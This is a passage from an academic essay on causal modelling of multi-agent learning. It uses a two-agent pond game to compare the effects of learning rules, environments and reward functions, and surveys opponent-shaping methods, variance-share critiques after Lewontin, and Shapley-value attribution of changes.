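$$\pi_A^{k+1} = L_A\left(\pi_A^k,\, \pi_B^k,\, \theta_H,\, \theta_{U_A},\, \varepsilon_A^k\right)$$

and likewise for B. Most learners have no direct access to the other agent's policy or to the dynamics. These appear in the formula because they determine the harvests that A learns from.

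Every arrow between policies now runs from an earlier update to a later one, so the cycle between the two policies disappears. No arrows lead into the starting policies or the random seed that generates the $\varepsilon$s. An experimenter can set both, and changing either can change the result, so they are causes in the same sense as the dynamics and the rewards.

An appendix to the paper by Kenton and colleagues shows how to turn such a series back into an ordinary mechanised diagram. Their example is a program that twice picks a slot-machine arm and receives a reward. Its second policy depends on the first arm and the first reward. The method removes those two nodes, leaving an arrow from the first reward's mechanism to the second policy, and then merges the two copies of each mechanism. Observing a merged node means observing the later copy, and intervening on it means setting both. With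 two agents, if each agent's earlier policy affects the other's later one, the same merging would produce a cycle between their policies.

A frozen policy is the last node in the series, so a reward function that changes after training has nothing left to act through.

### Settable systems

White and Chalak (2009) had already modelled learning as a causal process of this kind in *Settable Systems*. Pearl's causal models require a system of equations to have exactly one solution, and White and Chalak wanted to extend these models to optimisation, equilibrium and learning. In their framework, every variable has two roles. Its response is the value its own equation gives it, and its setting is a value that someone imposes and that other variables respond to.

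The modeller also states which variables respond together. If A and B each respond to a setting of the other, the result is a pair of best-response functions, which exist regardless of how many equilibria the game has. If A and B respond jointly, the result is an equilibrium, and if the game has several equilibria, the modeller has to include a rule for selecting one.

For learning, White and Chalak use a general scheme in which

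$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t\, M_t(x_t, w_t, z_{t+1}).$$

Here $w_t$ is what the agents have learned by step $t$ (such as the weights of a neural network), $x_t$ is their actions or internal states, $z_{t+1}$ is new data, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $M_t$ is the learning method. A second equation updates $x_t$. Later variables never affect earlier ones, so the system has no cycles.

White and Chalak count the starting values and the data as causes, because both can vary. They call the learning method and the payoff functions "attributes", constants of the system that therefore cannot be causes within it. Comparing the effects of learning rules, rewards and dynamics requires making all three variable, as mechanism nodes do.

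Hammond and colleagues say that settable systems and causal games differ in their level of abstraction. Settable systems specify the agents' algorithms and how they select an equilibrium, while causal games specify neither and are used to find what holds across the rational outcomes. Specifying the algorithm gives a more definite answer, but that answer may not hold for agents that learn differently.

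### The pond game with a learning rule

Replicator dynamics is a simple learning rule from evolutionary game theory. An agent takes an action more often if the action earns more than the agent's current average, and the change is proportional to the difference. In E2, restraint earns a selfish agent $2p - 1$ more than grabbing if its partner restrains itself with probability $p$. If both agents start with the same $p$, it therefore changes at the rate

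$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

At $p = 0.4$ the rate is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.048. Restraint becomes less common, which lowers its payoff further, and both agents end up grabbing. At $p = 0.6$ the rate is +0.048, and both end up restraining themselves. At 0.5 nothing changes, but any slight disturbance pushes the agents towards mutual grabbing or mutual restraint, so the mixed equilibrium is an unlikely result of training.

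If the agents start at different probabilities, both learn restraint when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, and both learn to grab when they add up to less than 1. For example, if A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.2, both learn to grab. If B starts at 0.4 instead, both learn restraint, so B's starting policy can determine what A learns.

In E1, a selfish agent learns to grab from either start, and an A with the team reward learns restraint in both environments. The final number of grabbers is then:

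| Both agents start at | E1, A selfish | E1, A on team reward | E2, A selfish | E2, A on team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When two selfish agents start at 0.4, moving them from E1 to E2 changes nothing, but switching A's reward in E2 removes two grabbers. When they start at 0.6, the two effects are reversed.

Replicator dynamics can also stop at points that are not equilibria, where best-responding agents would not get stuck. If $p$ is exactly 0, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0 and the policy never changes. An agent that never tries restraint cannot learn what reward it brings, so A would keep grabbing even with the team reward.

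The order of updates can matter as much as the starting point. Suppose that A restrains itself and B grabs in E2, and that under the learning rule each agent switches to the best response to its partner's last policy. If A updates first, it grabs, and both agents keep grabbing. If B updates first, both restrain themselves. If they update at the same time, they swap policies forever, and one of them grabs in every round.

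### Changing only the learning rule

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that a learning rule can change behaviour by itself. An ordinary, or "naive", learner updates its policy in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the co-player's policy stayed fixed. A learner using the paper's method, LOLA, assumes that the co-player will make a naive update next and accounts for how its own policy will affect that update.

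The pond game is small enough to calculate the difference. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that A and B restrain themselves. In E2 a selfish A expects to catch

$$V_A = 1 - p_A + 2p_B + 2p_A p_B.$$

A naive learner changes $p_A$ in proportion to the slope $\partial V_A / \partial p_A = 2p_B - 1$. A LOLA learner adds a second term:

$$\frac{\partial V_A}{\partial p_A} + \eta\, \frac{\partial V_A}{\partial p_B}\, \frac{\partial^2 V_B}{\partial p_A\, \partial p_B} = (2p_B - 1) + 4\eta(1 + p_A).$$

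The new term is A's benefit from B showing more restraint, multiplied by how much A's restraint pushes B's next update towards restraint. The number $\eta$ is the size of the update A expects from B.

If $\eta$ is 0.1 and both agents start at 0.4, the sum is −0.2 + 0.56 = 0.36. Two LOLA agents therefore learn restraint from a starting point where two naive agents learn to grab. The tipping point falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although the fish and the rewards are the same.

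In E1 the second term is zero because B gains exactly one fish by grabbing, whatever A does. A therefore cannot influence the direction in which B learns, and LOLA agents still grab.

Repetition changes this, because a policy can respond to the co-player's earlier moves. Foerster and colleagues used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, or almost constant defection, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. LOLA learners played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8%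 for naive learners.

Foerster and colleagues also paired the two types. The first player's average reward per round was:

| First player's rule | Co-player naive | Co-player LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

The first row shows that a naive learner gains 0.45 per round when only its co-player's learning rule changes. An experimenter who tracked only this agent might conclude that the game's payoffs had increased.

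*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) attributes the cooperation to the learning rule, since the agents remained self-interested. But this rule, LOLA, also gives agents extra information by giving them direct access to the co-player's policy. When Foerster and colleagues made agents infer that policy from observed behaviour, cooperation was weaker. In a game where taking the other player's coins hurts that player, LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with direct access and about 60% without it. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

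LOLA learners do not fit the best-response relation. *COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA learner facing another LOLA learner wrongly assumes its opponent is naive, and that LOLA can move agents away from stable points of ordinary learning. In the pond game, for example, when both agents grab in E2, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, but the LOLA formula gives $-1 + 4\eta$. Both agents therefore start to restrain themselves if $\eta$ is above 0.25.

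### Newer learning rules

Changing how many of the co-player's future updates a LOLA agent looks ahead can reverse LOLA's result. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) varied this setting in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Over 64 random seeds, agents that looked a few steps ahead learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while those that looked many steps ahead learned to extort and got low rewards. An extorting agent makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping most of the gains, which works on a naive learner but fails when both players try it.

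Meulemans and colleagues developed another learning rule that does not need access to co-players' policies. One training episode for their agent spans many games, and its co-players update their policies between games. The agent sees the whole history and learns which of its actions lead its co-players to behave better later. In a simplified setting where payoffs could be calculated exactly, groups that mixed these learning-aware agents with naive learners came to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents defected (32 seeds each). An agent's final policy therefore depends on its co-players' learning rules as well as its own.

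Their tests with neural networks isolate the effect of the learning rule more clearly. They trained the same network in the same mixed groups with an earlier rule, M-FOS, which gives too much weight to the current game relative to later ones. The whole group defected under M-FOS, whereas the learning-aware agents cooperated with each other under the new rule.

They also tried a game much like Gathering, in which two players collect apples, clean a river so that apples grow faster, and can freeze each other with a beam. Agents trained with the new rule fired the beam less often, shared the cleaning more evenly and collected more reward than agents trained with the older rules. The growth rules and rewards were the same for all agents, so scarcity and selfish rewards are not the only possible explanations of a fight over apples. But the experiment had only five seeds.

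Language models can show the same effect. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small Gemma models on repeated two-player games. In the baseline, both models updated after every 20-round episode to raise their own reward. In the other condition, one model was a "shaper" that updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its earlier play had affected its partner's learning.

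One of the games, Stag Hunt, resembles E2. Both players do best if both hunt stag, but hunting hare is safer. Nine of ten baseline runs ended with both hunting hare, and the average reward across all ten was 1.30. With a shaper, both players consistently ended up hunting stag and averaged 3.96 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners defected and got 1.00 each, while a shaper got 3.96 and its partner only 0.10. A learning rule that looks further ahead can therefore lead to cooperation in one game and exploitation in another.

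In Chicken, the seed alone determined which player swerved in the baseline. Each of the ten runs reached one of the two equilibria in which only one player swerves, so one player did better in every run, though both averaged a reward of 2.00 across runs. With a shaper, the outcome was predictable, and the shaper got 2.98 while its partner got 1.01.

Unlike ordinary learners, the shaper also received a running summary of past play. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode, and found that this information alone was not enough for it to shape a partner. This control only partly rules out extra information as the cause, because the shaper's summary covered earlier episodes too.

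The most recent of these experiments suggests that cooperation does not require a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed policy with five randomly drawn probabilities. Nobody told the agents which type of opponent they faced. Agents learned to cooperate with each other under both a standard learning rule and a new one (10 seeds).

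Weis and colleagues then changed the training conditions. Agents learned to defect if they knew their opponent's identity or policy from the start, or if they trained only against another learner. In a mechanised diagram, the first change adds an information arrow and the second changes the co-players, so neither changes the reward function. The second change also removed some preliminary training, so the mix of opponents may not explain the whole difference.

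These agents also show that an agent with a frozen policy can still adapt. Weis and colleagues trained an agent against random fixed policies, froze its network and found that it still adapted to each opponent within a game. A new agent then learned to extort it. The frozen agent's policy never changed, because it already included how to adapt. The frozen agent also saw its own rewards, so it may be one of the frozen agents that can respond to a new reward function.

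### Testing which arrows exist

Experiments can show which mechanisms affect which policies. Kenton and colleagues use a leave-one-out test, which fixes every variable except $W$ and $V$, changes $W$ and checks whether the distribution of $V$ changes. If it changes for at least one combination of the fixed values, there is an arrow from $W$ to $V$.

One measures a policy by observing many episodes after learning has settled, with any change to a mechanism in place throughout training. To test whether B's reward function directly affects A's policy in the pond game, one would hold the pond, A's reward function and B's policy fixed, then train A twice, once with a selfish reward for B and once with the team reward. Each combination of two ponds, two reward functions for A and two policies for B (always grab and always restrain) needs one such pair of training runs, which makes eight pairs.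 The relevance test ruled out an arrow from B's reward function to A's policy, so A should learn the same policy in both runs of each pair.

A further test can distinguish an agent's objective from the environment. Suppose the experimenter makes A's reward independent of the harvest. A then has no reason to respond to a change from E1 to E2, so the dynamics matter to A only because they affect its reward. The corresponding test for the reward would cut the reward node's effects on other variables. It has none, so A's policy still responds to changes in its reward function as long as A's choices affect the harvest. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy "terminal", and use such arrows to identify decision and utility nodes.

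The method provably recovers the correct diagram for agents that always best-respond and break ties in a fixed order. With real learners, the test can produce both false positives and false negatives. If B restrains itself half the time in E2, a selfish A is indifferent, so two runs may end in different policies by chance. An experimenter might mistake this for an effect of B's reward function, which is why each comparison needs several seeds. A learner that never tries restraint may keep grabbing even under the team reward, and the test would miss the arrow from A's reward function to its policy.

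The results also depend on which variables the diagram includes. In one example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint affects the thermometer, which affects whether the readings are correct. When the diagram includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because someone would have built it differently to suit a different temperature scale.

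A more detailed diagram of a learning rule can likewise reveal more than one agent. Many learning rules train an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which predicts their rewards. Kenton and colleagues model these as two agents with different objectives. The actor's policy depends on the critic's predictions, so a change in the dynamics affects the policy only by changing those predictions. A less detailed diagram shows the pair as a single agent that responds to the dynamics directly.

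### Objective, environment or neither

One could argue that a LOLA agent simply has a different objective, because it maximises its payoff after the co-player's next update instead of its present payoff. The case is stronger for a newer rule, Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Where an ordinary learner uses its own advantage $A^i$, this rule uses

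$$A^i(s_t, a_t) + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^i(s_k, a_k) \right) A^j(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If earlier play has gone well for the agent, it favours actions that also benefit its co-players, and if it has gone badly, it favours actions that harm them. That looks like a reward for reciprocity.

But Advantage Alignment derives this term from the effect an agent has on other learners, and the agent's reward function still scores outcomes the same way. The pond game also shows that a learning rule and a reward function can have different effects. The LOLA rule and the team reward can both lead to restraint in E2, but in E1 only the team reward makes A restrain itself.

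One can argue that, from a learner's point of view, its co-players' learning rules are part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues treat these rules as part of the dynamics of a larger game, because they determine how the co-players will behave in the next episode. This is useful for designing one agent. But it has the same drawback as counting co-players as environment when the aim is to separate causes, since A's learning rule would be part of A and also part of B's environment.

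Giving the learning rule its own node avoids both problems and reflects the fact that experimenters can change the rule while keeping the rewards and dynamics fixed. The node can also have causes. In Foerster and colleagues' table, a player does better with LOLA whichever rule its co-player uses. A developer who knew this would choose LOLA for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and might choose another rule for another game. In a diagram that includes the developer, the learning rule is therefore the developer's decision, and changing the rewards or dynamics could change it.

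Even with separate nodes, it may be unclear what counts as keeping the learning rule the same. A naive learner's update is its learning rate times the slope of its expected reward, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. For LOLA agents, doubling the rewards can change the outcome. Suppose two of them start at 0.2 in E2, with $\eta$ at 0.1. The formula gives −0.6 + 0.48 = −0.12, and both learn to grab. Doubling both agents' rewards doubles the first term and quadruples the second, which gives −1.2 + 1.92 = 0.72, and both learn restraint. The best responses and equilibria stay the same. An experimenter who kept $\eta$ at 0.1 would attribute the change to the rewards. One who halved $\eta$ to compensate would find no change.

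## What it means for one cause to matter more

Showing that the environment matters more than the objective takes more than a fixed learning rule and exact knowledge of both effects. The effect of each cause may depend on the other cause, so one has to decide how to combine the effects. One also has to show that the changes to the environment and the objective were comparable in size.

### Causes that interact

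Two causes interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the pond game, let $x$ be the expected number of grabbers in E2 when A is selfish, which is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the equilibrium. The other combinations have one answer each: 2 in E1 with a selfish A, 1 in E1 with the team reward, and 0 in E2 with the team reward. Switching A to the team reward therefore changes the number by −1 in E1 and by $-x$ in E2, and the interaction is the difference between these effects:

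$$(-x) - (-1) = 1 - x.$$

Suppose selfish agents in E2 both grab, so $x = 2$. Starting from E1 with a selfish A, moving the pond alone removes no grabbers, changing the reward alone removes one, and doing both removes two. The second grabber stops only if both changes happen, so it makes no sense to ask which change was responsible.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrates the problem in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions can be compared by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick does not show who contributed more.

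Scientists often avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with variation in each cause, usually with an analysis of variance. Suppose that $x = 2$ and an experimenter trains agents many times, with a quarter of the runs in each combination of pond and reward. The average number of grabbers is 1.25 overall, 1.5 in E1 and 1 in E2. Each environment's average differs from the overall average by 0.25, so the variance for the environment is 0.25² = 0.0625. The averages for the two reward functions are 2 and 0.5, so the variance for the objective is 0.75² = 0.5625. The total variance is 0.6875, and the remaining 0.0625 is the interaction. The shares are therefore 9% for the environment, 82% for the objective and 9% for the interaction.

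### Lewontin's case against variance shares

Lewontin argued that heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences, describes one population and does not measure how strongly a cause works. A trait with a heritability of 100% can still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why inborn disorders of metabolism can be treatable.

The formulas show where the dependence on the population comes from. Let $q$ be the fraction of runs in E2 and $r$ the fraction with the team reward, chosen independently. *A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* gives general expressions for the variances, which in the pond game become

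$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{environment}} &= \left[(1-r)(x-2) - r\right]^2 q(1-q) \\
V_{\text{objective}} &= \left[(1-q) + qx\right]^2 r(1-r) \\
V_{\text{interaction}} &= (1-x)^2\, q(1-q)\, r(1-r).
\end{aligned}
$$

The square brackets contain the average effect of each cause, apart from its sign. This average depends on how common each value of the *other* cause is. The last factors measure how much each cause varies.

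If $x = 2$ and half the runs are still in each pond, but A gets the team reward in 95% of runs instead of 50%, the environment's share rises from 9% to 66% and the objective's falls from 82% to 31%, even though the agents behave as before in each of the four combinations of pond and reward. The interaction's share falls to 3%, although the interaction itself is still −1, so a small interaction share does not show that the causes act independently.

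Lewontin also points out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If every run takes place in E2, half the runs have two grabbers and half have none, so the variance is 1, compared with 0.6875 when the pond varied. The environment's 9% is therefore not the amount by which variance would fall if all ponds were alike.

Lewontin allows one exception, which is that an analysis of variance can recover the effects if they are additive, meaning that each cause has the same effect whatever the value of the other. In the pond game this happens when $x = 1$, because each change always removes one grabber. But the *shares* still depend on how much each cause varies. With the team reward in 95% of runs, the environment accounts for 84% of the variance and the objective for 16%, although their effects are equal.

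The formulas also require pond and reward to vary independently. Suppose instead that developers use the team reward in 80% of E2 runs and 20% of E1 runs. With $x = 1$, each cause contributes 0.25 to the variance, and the association between them adds 0.3. That 0.3 is 37.5% of the total and cannot be assigned to either cause.

Lewontin recommends replacing variance shares with the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent for the pond game is the number of grabbers in each of the four combinations of pond and reward.

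### Replies to Lewontin

Sesardic (1993), in *Heritability and Causality*, calls these difficulties "greatly exaggerated" and argues that, to the extent that they are real, they may undermine environmental explanations even more. This is partly right for the pond game, since the shares of both causes depend on the mix of runs, but it gives no reason to trust either share.

Nobody can say how many of a person's 70 kg are due to genes, but Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, points out that one can still ask what produces differences in weight within a population. Egeland argues that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of those differences, even if the figure applies only to that population. The argument assumes that there is no large interaction or association between the causes. It supports the claim that a cause has some effect,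 but showing that one cause matters more than another would require much more.

*On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) gives the most precise reply. It shows that when genotype and environment neither interact nor are associated, the share of variance attributed to genotype equals the percentage by which variance would fall under an intervention that gave everyone the same genotype. In its first example, two types of plant have the following heights in three environments.

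| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Type 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Type accounts for 60% of the variance, and making all the plants the same type reduces the variance by 60%, whichever type it is. If the heights of type 2 are instead 27, 20 and 13, type accounts for 50%. Making every plant type 1 then reduces the variance by 66%, while making every plant type 2 reduces it by 34%. The share of the variance that type accounts for is the average of these two reductions.

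The same holds in the pond game with $x = 2$ and equal numbers of runs. Fixing the pond at E1 reduces the variance by 64%, and fixing it at E2 raises the variance by 45%. These effects average to the environment's 9% reduction. The average therefore has a causal meaning, but someone about to fix the pond needs the figure for the setting they will use.

Lewontin notes that norms of reaction for complex human traits are impossible to measure, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Researchers on human traits may therefore have to report shares of variance instead. Experimenters who train simulated agents can usually run every combination of a few environments and rewards, so they have less reason to replace the full table of results with a share of variance.

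### Effects from a stated baseline

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, accepts Lewontin's criticism but thinks that one can still compare causes. The strength of a cause $C$ is the difference it makes when the background $W$ stays the same:

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W).$$

Here $E$ is the size of the outcome, $C_1$ is the actual value of the cause and $C_0$ is the alternative. A cause has no single strength, because its strength depends on both $C_0$ and $W$.

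The alternative should rarely be the complete absence of a cause. Northcott points out that a plant with no genes and a plant with no environment would both have zero height, so each cause would get credit for the plant's entire height. Likewise, without dynamics there would be no pond game, and without a reward function there would be nothing to train A on.

If the baseline is E1 with a selfish A, moving the pond changes the number of grabbers by $x - 2$ and switching the reward changes it by −1, so the environment has the larger effect if $x = 0$ and the smaller one if $x = 2$. If the baseline is E1 with the team reward, the two effects are equal in size in every equilibrium, because moving the pond removes one grabber and making A selfish adds one.

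An effect measured from a baseline has a clear meaning for someone who is at that baseline and will change only the environment or only the objective. It is less useful for explaining what happened when both changed, because the separate effects may not add up to the total effect.

### Dividing a change between mechanisms

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, devised a method for cases where several mechanisms have changed. It applies the Shapley value, which Triantafyllou and colleagues used to divide an effect among agents, to mechanisms: one replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and averages each one's contribution over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ changed mechanisms and $\psi(T)$ is the outcome when only those in $T$ have their new form, mechanism $j$ receives

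$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\left[\psi(T \cup \{j\}) - \psi(T)\right].$$

For the move from E1 with a selfish A to E2 with the team reward, there are only two orders. The shares are

$$\phi_{\text{environment}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-2) + (0-1)\right] = \frac{x-3}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{objective}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-2) + (0-x)\right] = -\frac{1+x}{2}.$$

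They always add up to −2, the total change. The table gives them alongside the variance shares for equal numbers of runs.

| What selfish agents do in E2 | Shapley shares (environment, objective) | Variance shares (environment, objective, interaction) |
|---|---|---|
| Both grab | −0.5, −1.5 | 9%, 82%, 9% |
| Each grabs half the time | −1, −1 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Both restrain themselves | −1.5, −0.5 | 82%, 9%, 9% |

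Under both measures, the ranking reverses with the equilibrium, even though the move starts and ends with the same numbers of grabbers in every row. The difference comes entirely from E2 with a selfish A, a combination that occurs at neither the start nor the end.

The two measures rank the causes the same way here because both depend on each cause's average effect. Variance shares depend on the square of that effect, so they exaggerate the gap between the causes. When both selfish agents grab in E2, the objective has three times the environment's average effect but nine times its variance share.

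#### What counts as a changed mechanism

Budhathoki and colleagues assume that each mechanism can change without affecting the others, but policies in a game violate this assumption. If one compared recordings from before and after the move and treated A's and B's policies as two more changed mechanisms, each policy would receive −1 and the environment and the objective would both receive 0, because the number of grabbers depends only on the policies. Getting the shares in the table requires replacing only the dynamics and the reward function, and letting the agents adapt after each replacement.

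*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the Shapley value to explain why a predictive model does worse in a new setting, and it gives another example of why the mechanisms matter. A model predicts $Y$ from $X$. In one case $Y$ causes $X$ and the distribution of $Y$ shifts, while in the other $X$ causes $Y$ and the distribution of $X$ shifts. The model's performance changes by the same amount in both cases, but a different mechanism is responsible. Similarly, in the pond, a penalty for grabbing counts towards the objective if it is a fine and towards the environment if it destroys fish.

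Adding a third mechanism, such as the agents' starting policies, can change the comparison between the first two. Suppose training follows the replicator dynamics described earlier, and the agents' starting probability of restraint rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when the pond and the reward change. The environment and the objective each have a share of −5/6, and the starting policies have a share of −1/3. The objective would have a larger share than the environment if the starting probability were fixed at 0.4, and a smaller one if it were fixed at 0.6.

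#### Whether every order is possible

In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) study changes in measures such as an online shop's revenue. They object that when changes have only one causal order, the Shapley value averages over impossible orders, and they propose following the causal order instead.

Suppose developers first moved the pond to E2 and later changed A's reward, and the selfish agents kept grabbing in between. The first step removed no grabbers and the second removed two. The Shapley shares of −0.5 and −1.5 average this order with the reverse one, in which each step would have removed one grabber. For explaining this history, 0 and −2 are better answers. But if the developers made both changes at once, neither order is more correct, and averaging treats the two changes equally.

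Either way, we need the outcome for a mixed case, where one mechanism has changed and the other has not. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori et al., 2024) shows how to estimate this outcome from data on the old and new situations alone, and relates the result to natural direct and indirect effects. The method requires overlap, meaning that the old data must include the kinds of cases that occur in the new situation. Records of agents who always grabbed in E1 would contain no examples of mutual restraint, so they could not show what it leads to.

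### How finely a cause controls the outcome

Causal specificity is a different notion of importance. A dimmer has more specific control over a lamp than an on-off switch, as Weber explains in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, even if both can turn the lamp fully on. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, measure this by how much setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

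$$I(Y; \hat{C}) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y).$$

The hat means that someone sets $C$ by intervention. $H$ is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The intervention matters because, as Simoes (2024) notes, ordinary information measures can be misleading when there are hidden common causes or biased samples.

In the pond game with equal numbers of runs and $x = 2$, half the runs have two grabbers, a quarter have one and a quarter have none, so the entropy of the number of grabbers is 1.5 bits. Setting the reward leaves 0.5 bits of entropy on average, and setting the pond leaves 1 bit. The objective's specificity is therefore 1 bit and the environment's is 0.5 bits. If $x = 0$, the two specificities swap.

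Specificity does not measure the size of an effect. If the outcomes were 200, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the number of bits would stay the same. Bourrat adds in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that the term covers at least two concepts, and that most of the information measures capture only one.

Like variance shares, specificity depends on how probable each value of the cause is. Weber describes a fruit-fly gene with a transcript that cells can cut and rejoin in 38,016 ways, each giving a different protein. Griffiths and colleagues calculated a specificity of 15.2 bits for this process. They calculated 0 bits for the DNA because they assumed that all the cells in one fly's brain had the same DNA. A zero of this kind shows only that the cause did not vary. In the Gathering experiments, the reward function was the same in every setting, so its specificity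 and variance share would also be zero, however much the rewards contributed to the fighting.

Weber distinguishes three sets of values over which to measure specificity: those that actually occur, all possible ones, and those that are relevant. If only actual values are used, the result depends heavily on how common each one is, while the full set includes possibilities too strange to matter. Weber prefers relevant values, which in biology are those that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally.

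### Small changes and drastic ones

So far the comparison has been between one particular change in the environment and one in the reward. A study that compares a slight change in reward with a completely different environment will probably find that the environment matters more, but that result may only reflect the choice of changes.

Both changes in the pond game can be gradual. Let A's reward be its own harvest plus $w$ times B's harvest, so that $w = 0$ is the selfish reward and $w = 1$ is the team reward. In E1, A's gain from grabbing is $1 - 3w$, whatever B does. A therefore grabs until $w$ passes 1/3 and then restrains itself. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.3 does not change A's behaviour, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 makes A stop grabbing.

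To vary the environment, let the harvests move a fraction $e$ of the way from E1 to E2. If its partner shows restraint with probability $p$, a selfish agent gains $1 - 2ep$ by grabbing. When $e$ is below 0.5, grabbing is always better, so two selfish agents both grab. When $e$ is at least 0.5, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

Two researchers could then start from E1 with selfish agents, both measure correctly, and reach opposite conclusions. One compares $w = 0.3$ with a full move to E2, and finds that changing the reward has no effect while changing the environment may stop both agents from grabbing. The other compares $w = 1$ with $e = 0.4$, and finds that changing the reward stops one agent from grabbing while changing the environment stops neither.

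Comparing equal steps in $w$ and $e$ would not show which matters more, because a weight on someone else's fish and a shift in the harvest table have no common unit, and either scale could be stretched without changing the game. Variance shares measure both causes by their effects on the outcome, but Lewontin points out that a small share may mean either that the cause hardly varied or that the outcome hardly responds to it.

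#### Realistic ranges

Weber's idea of relevant values suggests comparing the effects of each cause within the range that designers might realistically use. Suppose the ranges are $w$ from 0 to 0.5 and $e$ from 0 to 0.4. Starting from selfish agents in E1, some realistic rewards would remove one grabber, but no realistic change in the environment alone would remove any. Both ranges must be set by equally strict standards, because allowing any physically possible pond but only rewards that a company has already used would favour the environment.

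#### Equal cost

Northcott describes a farmer who can improve either the fertiliser or the breed of plant. In one pair of options, better fertiliser would raise the average height by 7.5 and better breeds would raise it by 2.5. In another pair, fertiliser would raise it by 3 and breeds by 5. Which cause matters more to the farmer depends on which options the same budget can buy.

Suppose a budget for the pond pays for either $w = 0.4$ or $e = 0.4$. Changing the reward then removes one grabber, while changing the environment removes none. At other prices, the same budget might pay for $w = 0.2$ or $e = 0.6$. Changing the reward would then remove no grabbers, while changing the environment could remove both or neither, depending on the equilibrium. This comparison is useful to an authority with money to spend, but less useful for simulated agents, where a slight change and a drastic one may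 both take a single line of code.

#### Equal probability

One can also compare changes that are equally likely. Suppose that 90% of designers choose a $w$ below 0.5 and 90% of ponds have an $e$ below 0.3, so that $w = 0.5$ and $e = 0.3$ are equally unusual. Starting from selfish agents in E1, changing $w$ to 0.5 removes a grabber, but changing $e$ to 0.3 does not. This comparison requires data on a population of designs, and the result may not hold for another population.

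The probability of the other conditions matters too. Lu and Bourrat use an example from Pearl in which a fire needs both a struck match and oxygen. Striking a match raises the probability of fire by the probability that oxygen is present, which is almost 1, whereas supplying oxygen raises it by the probability that someone strikes a match, which is usually small. People therefore blame the match. Similarly, changing A's reward would usually remove two grabbers if nearly every pond were E2 and selfish agents there grabbed, but only one if nearly every pond were E1.

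### Comparisons that hold up

One cause matters more than another regardless of baseline if its effect is at least as large from every baseline. When selfish agents in E2 both grab, the objective meets this condition, because its effect is larger than the environment's from three of the four baseline combinations of pond and reward and equal from the fourth. When selfish agents in E2 restrain themselves, the environment meets it instead. An experimenter who knows which equilibrium training reaches can therefore rank the two causes without averaging over baselines.

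If the equilibrium is unknown, one can still compare what each change guarantees. Starting from E1 with selfish agents, switching to the team reward is certain to remove one grabber, while moving the pond to E2 may remove none, one or two. An authority should change the reward if it wants the best guaranteed result, or move the pond if it is willing to risk removing no grabbers for a chance of removing both. It can make this choice without deciding which cause matters more in general.

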